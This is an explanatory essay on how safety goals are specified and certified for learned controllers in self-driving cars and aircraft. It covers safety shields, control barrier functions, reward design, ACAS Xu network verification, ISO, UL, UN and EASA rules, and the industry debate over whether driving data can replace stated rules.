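The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, so opening at 93 can lead to 99, but opening at 94 could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres if the valve closes for three seconds. The program derived both thresholds from the requirements and the description of the tank.

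A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. Replacement also works with a network that has finished training. The shield then has to stay in place permanently, because the network may still propose unsafe actions, even if they were penalized during training.

Cars and robots move continuously, so engineers often use a control barrier function instead of a list of states. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe. The monitor requires every action $u$ to satisfy

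$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, describe a filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible:

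$$\min_u \;\lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

Suppose a car is approaching a parked lorry and must stay at least 5 metres away. If $d$ is the distance to the lorry and $v$ the car's speed, then $h = d - 5$ and $\dot h = -v$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ per second, the condition becomes $v \le 0.2\,(d-5)$. At 55 metres the limit is 10 m/s, so the filter reduces a proposed speed of 14 m/s to 10 and leaves a proposed 8 unchanged. *ShieldNN* (2020) builds this kind of filter for neural-network controllers, and the filter is itself a neural network.

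### What the guarantee depends on

The filter needs an accurate model of how the system moves. In the lorry example, following the limit down from 20 m/s requires braking at $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ m/s². On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the filter would issue the right speeds, but the car would not slow down fast enough to match them. The shield has the same weakness. If a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres per second, a valve that opens at 93 litres can let in 9 litres before it is allowed to close, and the tank overflows. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof covers only tanks that behave as the engineers described.

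Taylor and colleagues tested a filter that limits how far and how fast a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, may tip. When they changed the vehicle's mass and electrical properties by up to 15% without updating the filter, it failed to keep the Segway safe. They then let the Segway run, measured how $h$ actually changed, trained a model to predict the error, and repeated the process with the corrected filter. This eventually produced safe behaviour in simulation and on a real Segway. The method is ordinary supervised learning, with targets taken from the recordings. The data corrected the filter's predictions of how the vehicle moves, but the tipping limit remained the one the engineers had written.

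Road conditions vary much more than 15%. Koopman and colleagues calculated RSS distances for two cars at 25 m/s under different assumptions about braking. The distances ranged from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one that can barely slow down, to 727 metres for the opposite case. They propose dividing conditions into many narrow categories, such as dry flat road or icy hill, and proving safety within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right category.

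A monitor also needs correct perception. In the RSS example, overestimating the front car's speed by 2 m/s makes the permitted gap about 5 metres too short. If the sensors miss the front car, the monitor permits any gap. Koopman and colleagues note that filtering the measurements helps but cannot rule out a run of bad readings.

Limits can help a great deal even when no proof applies. The hand-written speed rule in Gao and colleagues' driving network prevented most of the network's front collisions in simulation, even though the rule relied on estimates that could be wrong.

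### Rewards that rank outcomes wrongly

Designers have more opportunities to make mistakes with a reward than with a monitor, because a reward has to compare every possible result with every other, while a monitor only has to separate permitted actions from forbidden ones.

Suppose a reward gives a car 100 points for a 10-kilometre trip, spread evenly along the route, and deducts 10 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40 points, more than a parked car, which earns nothing. Raising the penalty to 60 lowers the score for that crash to 50 − 60 = −10, which is worse than staying parked. But a car that completes one trip for every ten that end in a crash halfway would still score the same as a parked car, at 100 − 10 × 10 = 0, while crashing every 6 kilometres on average.

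With this reward, the break-even distance between crashes, in kilometres, is the penalty divided by 10. American drivers average one reported crash per 850,000 kilometres. To require a crash rate at least that low, the penalty would have to be 8.5 million points, as much as 85,000 completed trips earn.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied both tests to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, examined ten closely, and could calculate the relevant totals for nine. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total for crashing halfway than for staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds and still be acceptable.

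One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, and the papers describe research prototypes rather than cars on sale. The estimate for drunk teenagers could also be well off, but it is very unlikely to be off by a factor of 2,000. The findings are still good evidence that experts can publish a badly wrong reward without noticing.

A practical reason for low crash penalties is that a controller losing millions of points per crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that trainers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, or start with a controller that already drives reasonably well.

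They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving instead of results, for example by penalising lane changes. That penalty discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. The bonuses described earlier, which cancel out over a drive, can guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. Eight of the papers they examined closely used rewards to guide learning, but none discussed a guarantee that those rewards would leave the best behaviour unchanged.

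Even a measure of progress that looks sensible can be wrong. If taxis earn points in proportion to the distance they cover, one that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues also asked researchers how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight groups that answered had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove to their satisfaction. The written reward therefore came partly from people watching the car and judging its behaviour, much as they would when labelling outcomes. They judged only the situations that came up in testing, but the reward also applied in every other situation.

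One suggestion is to express everything in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the risk of a death costs around 13 cents per mile. This makes the trade-off between speed and safety explicit, though somebody still has to put a price on frightening a passenger or breaking a law. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that researchers still give reward design too little attention, and that conflicting objectives remain difficult to combine.

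### Omitted cases, conflicts and excessive caution

A goal stated with careful mathematics can still leave something out. In work supported by Intel, which then owned Mobileye, Koopman and colleagues found that the RSS distance formula misses some crashes because it compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back.

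For example, suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the gap shrinks by 0.75 metres during the response time and by another 1.1 metres before the rear car slows to the front car's speed. The cars therefore crash if they start less than 1.9 metres apart. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues added a term for the case where it brakes harder.

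Some omissions are harder to repair with a formula. The lead car may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than brakes allow, or swerve to reveal a much slower vehicle just ahead. RSS is designed to prevent a car from causing crashes and to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that it can't rule out every crash, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop the surrounding cars from hitting it.

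Rules that are sensible separately can also conflict. RSS only requires a car to limit its acceleration, so a car surrounded by others can calculate a limit for each of them and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a duty to speed up slightly when another car approaches fast from behind. If the car in front then braked, the car in the middle would have to accelerate and brake at once. Resolving this would mean considering all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and a different proof.

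Designers can avoid many omissions by assuming the worst, but the car may then be useless. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car that changed lanes only if no other driver had to adjust would block traffic in most countries. Koopman and colleagues point out that a car which expected a child to run out from behind every parked vehicle would cause permanent gridlock. They suggest lowering the speed limit when there are signs of danger, such as a ball rolling into the street. Zhou and Li's simulated car was also useless under its strictest speed limit, because it could never leave the valley.

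Monitors can also prevent a controller from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) considers controllers that, without a filter, would reach their target from any starting point. It characterises how adding a filter can make the system settle in the wrong place, repeat the same movements forever, or move away without limit. The simplest case is an obstacle directly between a robot and its target. The controller keeps directing the robot straight ahead and the filter keeps cancelling the movement, so the robot obeys the safety rule but stands still and never reaches the target.

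### Terms that only examples can define

Engineers can write the safe-distance rule entirely in metres and seconds. A rule against hitting pedestrians needs a definition of "pedestrian" that a program can apply to camera images, and nobody has managed to write one. A program can't use the definition "a person on foot" to identify which pixels show a person. The definition also leaves doubtful cases, such as someone pushing a bicycle or kneeling beside a broken-down car.

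Developers collect images, have people label the pedestrians, and train a network to reproduce the labels. These labels become the working definition of "pedestrian", so a rule about pedestrians that looks fully explicit depends on supervised learning for one of its terms. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. US accident investigators found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

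The network usually outputs a probability, and the engineers have to choose the threshold above which the rule applies. A lower threshold makes the car ignore fewer people but brake more often for shadows and statues. Like the braking figure in the RSS formula, this threshold is a choice about acceptable risk.

Legal terms also acquire their meaning through examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that courts gradually clarify what counts as careful driving by ruling on past accidents. RSS replaces "careful" with numbers, so people can check whether a car complies, but they can still disagree about whether the numbers capture what the courts meant. Knox and colleagues had less success with "passenger experience", which they call underdefined. They considered two measures that would serve as outcome labels collected from passengers: surveys, which are subject to bias, and records of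 whether passengers use the service again.

Stating rules in physical terms reduces the need for labelled examples. The RSS formula applies to anything ahead whose speed, position and maximum braking the car can estimate, whether or not it recognises the object. But a loaded lorry and a motorcycle brake differently, and the car needs labelled examples to tell them apart if it is to leave a smaller gap behind the lorry than behind the motorcycle.

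## What safety standards and regulators ask of a learned controller

A rule about pedestrians depends on a set of labelled images, so a safety engineer has to decide what those images can be used to prove. The usual methods of safety engineering don't cover this, because they rely on a written specification of what every part of the system should do.

### From hazard to test

Engineers first list the hazards, then write requirements that would prevent them. They break these down into requirements for each part, build the parts, and record which test checks which requirement. For a stop sign, the chain could look like this:

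| Step | Content | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car enters the junction without giving way | Accident records, expert review |
| Requirement for the car | Speed reaches zero within 2 m of the line | Drives on a test track |
| Requirement for the camera | Recognise the sign from 40 m away | Images taken at known distances |
| Requirement for the brakes | Slow the car at 3 m/s² within 0.5 s of a command | Brake tests |

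The 40 metres follow from the other numbers, because at 50 km/h a car covers 7 metres in half a second and another 32 while braking at 3 m/s². If the car overshoots the line in a test, engineers can trace the failure down through the requirements to the part that didn't meet its own. They also trace upwards, from each part to the requirement it serves. In aviation software, developers have to justify or remove any code that serves no requirement, because it might do something nobody wanted.

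Aviation relies on tracing because testing alone would take too long. For large aircraft, a catastrophic system failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that rate would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Regulators therefore accept disciplined development as part of the evidence.

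A neural network breaks the chain because none of its parameters corresponds to "40 metres", so a reviewer can't read the network to see whether it meets the camera requirement. In an end-to-end system, the chain breaks one step earlier, because there is no separate sign detector to set a requirement for. Repairs are also harder to contain, because retraining the network on more stop signs changes parameters that also affect how it responds to pedestrians. Engineers then have to repeat the other tests.

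*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), an aviation industry review, examines whether existing standards suit machine learning. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully through requirements passed down from the system to its parts.

### The training set as a requirement

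One response is to treat the training set as the missing requirement. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* proposes something similar, describing the data set as the part of the program that defines the desired behaviour. If this idea is taken literally, a training set of $N$ pairs is a list of $N$ requirements, each of the form "for this input, produce that output".

Engineers can check such a list by testing whether the network reproduces the outputs, having a second person repeat the labelling, and tracing every recording to its source. They can also look for contradictions, such as the car rolling through the stop sign in some recordings and stopping fully in others. The network cannot match both if its inputs are the same in each case.

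Coverage is harder to check. EASA's guidance on machine learning suggests dividing the range of each operating condition into intervals and counting the examples in every combination. Seven conditions with ten intervals each give ten million combinations. For camera images, the guidance acknowledges that nobody can list all possible backgrounds. Two networks can therefore fit every training example and still behave differently on other inputs.

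The list also can't show whether its own outputs are right. Safety engineers distinguish verification, which tests whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which tests whether those are the right requirements. If the recordings define correct driving, a car that rolls through the stop sign passes verification. Validation would have to compare the recordings with a requirement from outside the data, such as traffic law.

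A data set comes much closer to a complete requirement if it covers the whole range of situations and someone states why each output is correct. Aviation has a well-studied example.

### ACAS Xu: a stated goal compressed into networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, called the intruder, and advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Its developers began with a cost function that assigns a high cost to a near-collision and lower costs to unnecessary alerts and changes of advice. A program combined this function with a model of how aircraft move, computed the expected cost of each action in millions of situations, and stored the results in a table.

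The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for typical certified aircraft computers. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues used supervised learning to compress it, with situations as the inputs and the table's costs as the labels. Their training loss penalised errors more heavily if they could change which action looked best. A later version, with 45 networks, fits into less than 3 megabytes. The labels already encoded the developers' goal, so the networks did not have to infer it from anyone's flying.

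Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) then checked the networks with a program, Reluplex. For a given range of inputs, it tries to prove that a network always has a certain property or to find an input that violates it. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. That gives $2^{300}$ combinations, too many to try one by one. Reluplex treats the network as a system of linear inequalities and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to.

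People had to write the properties using numbers in place of ordinary words. One property required the network to advise a strong right turn if an intruder was near and approaching from the left. "Near" meant 250 to 400 feet away, and "from the left" meant 11 to 23 degrees to the left of the aircraft's nose. The intruder's heading also had to be within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the aircraft's. The proof covers only these ranges, which are much narrower than the English wording seems to imply.

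| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, slower intruder, "clear of conflict" never costs more than a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| For the same intruder, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Violated in nearly all |
| For an intruder straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved |
| Four properties of single networks, including the strong right turn | 1 each | Proved |
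| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

A violation in this table is not necessarily dangerous, since an unnecessary turn far from any other aircraft is mostly a nuisance. A violation also doesn't show whether the compression introduced the fault or the original table already had it.

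Verifiers soon became much faster. In 2018 Shiqi Wang and colleagues reported that their program ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. It took four hours to settle a property that Reluplex had not settled after more than five days.

But these properties concern single pieces of advice, whereas a collision results from a sequence of them. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied the closed loop in 2022, assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these favourable conditions, they found starting positions from which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision. Their paper concerns an early prototype, and the industry standard for ACAS Xu, published in 2020, uses tables rather than networks.

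Engineers can also compare the networks directly with the table, because the table gives an answer for every situation. In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses a network where its advice provably agrees with the table and uses pieces of the table everywhere else. Fleet recordings don't allow the same comparison in every situation, because they have no answer for situations that no driver met.

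### Standards and rules for road vehicles

ISO 26262, an older car standard, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a fault. For example, a camera can work as designed and still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448 requires developers to describe the intended behaviour, look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and reduce the remaining risk to a level they have justified. They classify situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and have to search for the unknown hazardous ones. The standard also treats a gap in the specification as a possible cause of harm. If nobody specified what the car should do at a flooded junction, the omission is a defect even if the network reproduces its training data perfectly.

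ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI components. Engineers derive safety requirements for the component from those for the vehicle. They then write requirements for the data sets, and design, verify, validate and maintain each data set much as they would a mechanical part. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional form that ISO has to review after three years.

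UL 4600, a voluntary American standard now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case. This is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for every claim. The standard lists topics that the argument must address, including training data, but sets no pass mark for driving. Developers must also measure whether their claims still hold on the road. For example, if they claim that the car detects pedestrians at 50 metres, they could count how often it first detects them at a shorter distance.

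These documents guide companies, but governments decide which cars may go on sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules take two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other form is a Global Technical Regulation, for a group of countries that includes the United States.

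According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global version requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. They must also make a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task safely, and monitor and report on the cars after sale. The guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft when the experts prepared for their September 2026 meeting.

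| Document | What developers must state | What they must show about data | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Intended behaviour and acceptable risk | Tests of known and previously unknown situations | Conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI component | Each data set meets its own requirements | Range of inputs the component must handle |
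| UL 4600 | Claims in a safety case | Training data support the claims | Where the car may drive, and what it does on leaving that domain |
| UN rules of 2026 | Safe performance of the driving task | Results from simulation, tracks, roads and cars in service | Conditions for which the system is designed |

A safety case leaves much of the goal specification to the manufacturer. Regulators can be more precise about a single manoeuvre. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is longer than

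$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² is only just enough to avoid a crash, and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the car must cope with any cut-in more than 1.18 seconds from impact, provided that the sideways movement was visible for long enough. A tester can apply this rule to any controller, whether engineers wrote it by hand or trained it on recordings.

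### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA's guidance of March 2024 gives more detail on how to certify a part that learns. It introduces "learning assurance", a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in the training process. The developer still begins with requirements for safety, function and operation, then defines the operating domain of the learned part, such as the range of altitudes or the brightness of the camera image.

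Requirements for the data come next, covering its accuracy, origin, labelling and completeness, and the test set's independence from the training set. In safety-related applications, the two sets must not share any examples. Training can also create new requirements, for example when a network needs a sharper camera. The developer has to pass these back to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft.

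EASA treats the types of learning separately. Its limits use the standard aviation scale, where level A covers parts whose failure could be catastrophic and level D covers parts whose failure would have minor effects.

| | Supervised | Unsupervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance of March 2024 | Detailed | A first set of objectives | Left for a later issue |
| Labels required | In all data sets | In the test set | Not yet specified |
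| Most critical level initially accepted | C | D | Not yet specified |

The entry for unsupervised learning matters most to whether data can replace stated goals, because a developer may train the network without labels but must label the test set according to written instructions before anyone can verify the result. EASA also excludes systems that continue to learn in operation, because their behaviour could change after the test. It prefers real test data except when a network imitates an accurate model, as the ACAS Xu networks imitate their table. In that case, the model may generate the whole test set.

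This guidance is not yet law. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation, which cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning for later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses in September. EASA (2026) released a draft of the next guidance for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

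The industry's own standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, has a narrower scope. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the first version will cover only models trained by supervised learning and then frozen. That would include behaviour cloning but exclude a controller that learned by trial and error. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has worked on machine learning since 2019. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) give June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard.

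### What a statistical guarantee certifies

EASA also wants developers to put a number on how much worse a network might do in operation than in development. The classical theory gives a bound on this gap for a network trained on $N$ examples:

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how complex the family of networks is, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. If $d$ is one million, guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point takes about 125 billion examples. The guidance therefore describes such bounds as often too loose for large networks and allows bounds based on test results instead.

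For a test-based bound, the engineer keeps $n$ examples out of training and counts the $k$ on which the finished controller fails. The upper bound $\varepsilon$ on its failure probability then solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

With no failures, this reduces to the rule of three. The drawback is that examples used for testing can't improve the controller. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a way to use all the data for both purposes. Besides the data and a training algorithm, their method needs a property $\varphi(h,z)$, which is 1 if controller $h$ behaves acceptably in situation $z$ and 0 if it doesn't. It also needs a measure of how badly a controller fails, such as how long a robot stays outside its permitted area. The basic procedure is a loop:

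1. Train a controller on a small part of the data.
2. Check the property on all the other examples.
3. If any of them violate it, move the worst one into the training part and train again.
4. Stop when every remaining example satisfies the property.

Suppose the loop stops after moving 40 of 2,000 examples into the training part. The controller handles the other 1,960 acceptably without having trained on them, so they serve as a kind of test. The guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate is somewhat above 40/2,000, or 2%. The guarantee is stronger when the loop picks fewer examples. It holds for any training algorithm, including those for neural networks, and doesn't require knowing how likely different situations are.

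The certificate covers only the chosen property. Suppose a controller imitates the most common behaviour at the stop sign and therefore always rolls through. If it completes 1,000 independent simulated approaches without a crash, we can use the test formula to certify with 95% confidence that it crashes in at most 0.3% of such approaches. If the property is "stops fully", the controller fails in all 1,000 runs. Without a property, there is nothing to check in the second step of the loop.

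The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as future situations. Recordings of wind can meet this condition because the controller does not affect the gusts. Recordings of traffic usually can't, because other drivers respond to the car. Engineers therefore need a model of how those drivers react before they can apply the method.

### Whether a low accident rate would be enough

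If a fleet has driven for years with few crashes, one could argue that nobody needs to specify its behaviour. Passengers and pedestrians care about injuries, and a good record is more direct evidence about injuries than a file of requirements. Governments also license human drivers without a mathematical definition of good driving. The ACAS Xu networks lend the argument some support, since they could satisfy several written properties and still cause a collision.

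This is a good argument against relying on behavioural rules alone, but it does not remove the need for a stated goal. "Fewer injuries per mile than human drivers" is itself a criterion, and somebody has to decide which injuries count and which drivers to compare with. A fleet with 2 reported crashes per million miles is slightly worse than the American average of 1.9, but if it operates only in a city where human drivers average 4, it crashes at half the local rate.

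Regulators can estimate a reliable death rate only after self-driving cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles, so they need other evidence to decide whether to approve the first thousand cars.

Even a reliable rate does not show how the car achieves it. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, although nobody had been injured. An average can also hide a rise in risk for one group. If a fleet cut total deaths from 100 to 80 a year while deaths among cyclists rose from 10 to 20, it would pass a test based on the total. A regulator who found this unacceptable would have to add a separate limit on cyclist deaths.

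## The dispute over whether driving data can replace stated rules

Tesla and Wayve argue that a car can learn nearly everything it needs from recorded driving. Waymo, Mobileye and General Motors (GM) also train large networks on recordings, but they say a safe car needs stated limits too. Each company has a commercial interest in its own answer. The case for relying on data has four premises:

1. People's judgement on the road is hard to write down as rules.
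2. Hand-written rules fail in situations that their writers did not foresee.
3. Recordings of human drivers contain good driving.
4. More recordings and more computing power will close whatever gap remains.

If all four are true, a network that learns from enough recordings should drive well without hand-written rules.

### Judgement that is hard to write down

In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that Tesla's earlier design had separate parts for recognising objects and for planning. That design was easier to debug, but Tesla abandoned it because the company found human values very hard to put into code.

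His simplest example is braking for an obstacle. A car travelling at 20 m/s can start braking 100 metres away at 2 m/s², or 50 metres away at 4 m/s². It stops in time either way, so a rule against collisions doesn't determine which is better. Braking too early makes the car slow, while braking too late makes passengers uncomfortable, and the best compromise changes with the speed and the situation.

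In another example, a large puddle covers the car's lane on a two-way road. The oncoming lane is empty and the car can see far ahead, so the sensible choice is to drive around the water. If an engineer sets a penalty of 3 for driving through a puddle and 10 for entering the oncoming lane, the car always drives through the water. If the engineer lowers the second penalty to 2, the car crosses over even on a blind bend. The engineer could add terms for visibility, traffic and the depth of the water, but every new term needs another number. In a post that Teslarati quotes, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about where to steer a runaway tram.

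The premise is convincing for choices like these. Knox and colleagues found badly designed driving rewards that experts had written, which also supports it. The premise is much weaker for limits, because a rule such as "Do not enter on red" can be written in one line, even though recognising the light requires a neural network.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who head Mobileye, object to leaving some of these judgements implicit. In their example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, driving slowly is safer if a child runs out, but driving too slowly holds up everyone else. They argue that this compromise affects all road users, so the public should be able to see it and influence it through regulation.

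Elluswamy's talk contains a partial reply. Engineers can prompt Tesla's network to output the objects, signs and road edges it has detected, or to explain a decision in plain language. According to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), a small version of the reasoning model already runs in customers' cars. These outputs can help engineers find a fault, but they don't let a regulator change how the car drives. A city that wants cars to pass parked vehicles at 25 km/h instead of 30 needs either a setting for that speed or a way to retrain the network until the cars slow to it.

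### Rules in situations nobody foresaw

Wayve states the second premise most directly. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, says that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" when something hard to predict happens (*Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, a 2026 Reuters story in Claims Journal). He says human drivers stay safe because they become more cautious when they don't know what will happen next.

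Elluswamy illustrates the point with videos of Tesla's car. In one, the car waits until the last of a group of chickens has crossed the road. In another, it reverses and goes around some geese because they are standing still. For a system with separate parts, someone would have to think of a category for animals that intend to cross before the car met the chickens. The recognition software would also have to send the planning software an estimate of how reliable its classification was, and such information easily gets lost between the two.

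In his most impressive video, a car ahead starts to spin on a motorway. Tesla's car brakes at about 4 m/s² before the other car has hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. Tesla chose these videos, so they show what the system can do but not how often it does so.

Waymo accepts part of this premise. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai writes that the industry once used separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and that this became impossible to maintain. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models and lets the data determine what is relevant. The remaining disagreement is about what should check driving decisions. Waymo told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

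The main objection to the premise is that unusual situations are difficult for learned systems too. Gao and colleagues made three driving networks fail turns by rotating the car 4 degrees, a much smaller departure from normal driving than a flock of geese. Imitation training does not ensure that a network drives more cautiously when its predictions are uncertain.

Some rules are also more brittle than others. A program that lists situations has no instruction for one missing from the list, while a safe-distance formula also covers objects nobody listed, such as a sofa on the motorway. Badrinarayanan's own description of human drivers as slowing down when they are unsure could also serve as a rule, though someone would have to decide how unsure the car must be before it slows down, and by how much.

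Independent experts have stayed neutral between Wayve and its critics. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop, but that he would not call either technology safer. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said that Wayve's way of handling unusual situations is one of several that might work. He expects safe deployment across the United States to take at least ten years.

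### Good driving in the recordings

Elluswamy states the third premise most boldly in a post quoted by Teslarati, where he claims that robots pick up people's values when they train on human data. But people's driving also reflects haste and habit, and a system that imitates drivers reproduces whatever they commonly do.

Tesla's own figures show how large this problem can be. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a live video in which Musk and Elluswamy tried an early end-to-end version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. Musk said the software had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign. At one junction, the car slowed down but rolled over the line. Elluswamy said only 0.5% of drivers in Tesla's data come to a full stop.

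At that rate, 1,000 approaches to a stop sign would include five full stops instead of the 100 in the earlier example. Making a full stop the most common behaviour would mean deleting at least 991 of the 995 rolls, or counting each full stop 200 times. According to Musk, Tesla trained the car specifically to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. The goal of stopping fully therefore came from the regulators, since drivers almost never did it.

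Hand-written software can also drive illegally. In 2022, before the switch to end-to-end driving, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its engineers had deliberately designed a feature of FSD to let the cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Still, a stated rule is easier to find and correct than a habit spread over millions of recordings.

Supporters of learning from data can reply that nobody proposes to copy the average driver. Musk said during the same drive that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, and Tesla selects the clips it trains on. This is a good reply, but supporters who make it concede much of the dispute, because someone must then know which recordings show good driving, and at a stop sign that knowledge came from the law.

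### More data and more computing power

The fourth premise depends on the size of Tesla's fleet. Elluswamy says its cars produce 500 years of driving data every day, or about 4.4 million hours. A situation that one car would meet once in about a million hours, or 114 years of non-stop driving, should therefore occur about four times a day across the fleet. This answers much of the worry that dangerous situations are too rare to learn from.

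Tesla can't store all of this data, so its cars have to pick out the useful moments. Elluswamy says engineers can set explicit triggers, run small networks that look for particular kinds of scene, or compare what the driving network predicted with what happened. The first two methods require an engineer to decide what to look for. The third can find situations nobody thought of, but it detects prediction errors rather than bad driving. For example, it would flag a full stop at a stop sign if the network had predicted that the driver would roll through.

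In 2023, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua doubted that more data would be enough. They estimated that Tesla's system went roughly one hour between failures in Musk's live video, and argued that every tenfold improvement would be harder than the one before. A January article in Fortune (2025) cited a website that collects drivers' reports, which put city driving at 40 miles between critical interventions, up from 21. Tesla has since started a robotaxi service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. These facts point to real progress, but they don't show how quickly the remaining failures are disappearing. The website's figures also depend on which drivers choose to report and what each considers critical.

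Elluswamy also appeals to the "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a task. In chess and Go, two of his examples, programs mastered the game without needing human strategies, but they still needed the rules that define a win. The lesson is a good reason to let a network work out how to drive, but someone still has to define success, which has no agreed measure in traffic.

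Elluswamy's account of testing leads to the same conclusion. He calls evaluation the hardest of Tesla's problems, because a network can match recorded drivers very well and still drive badly. Tesla therefore trained a world model, which generates video from all eight cameras in response to the network's actions. Any driving, including bad driving, is useful for training this model. Engineers can use it to rerun an old failure with a new network, or to make another car cut across the path of the car the network is driving.

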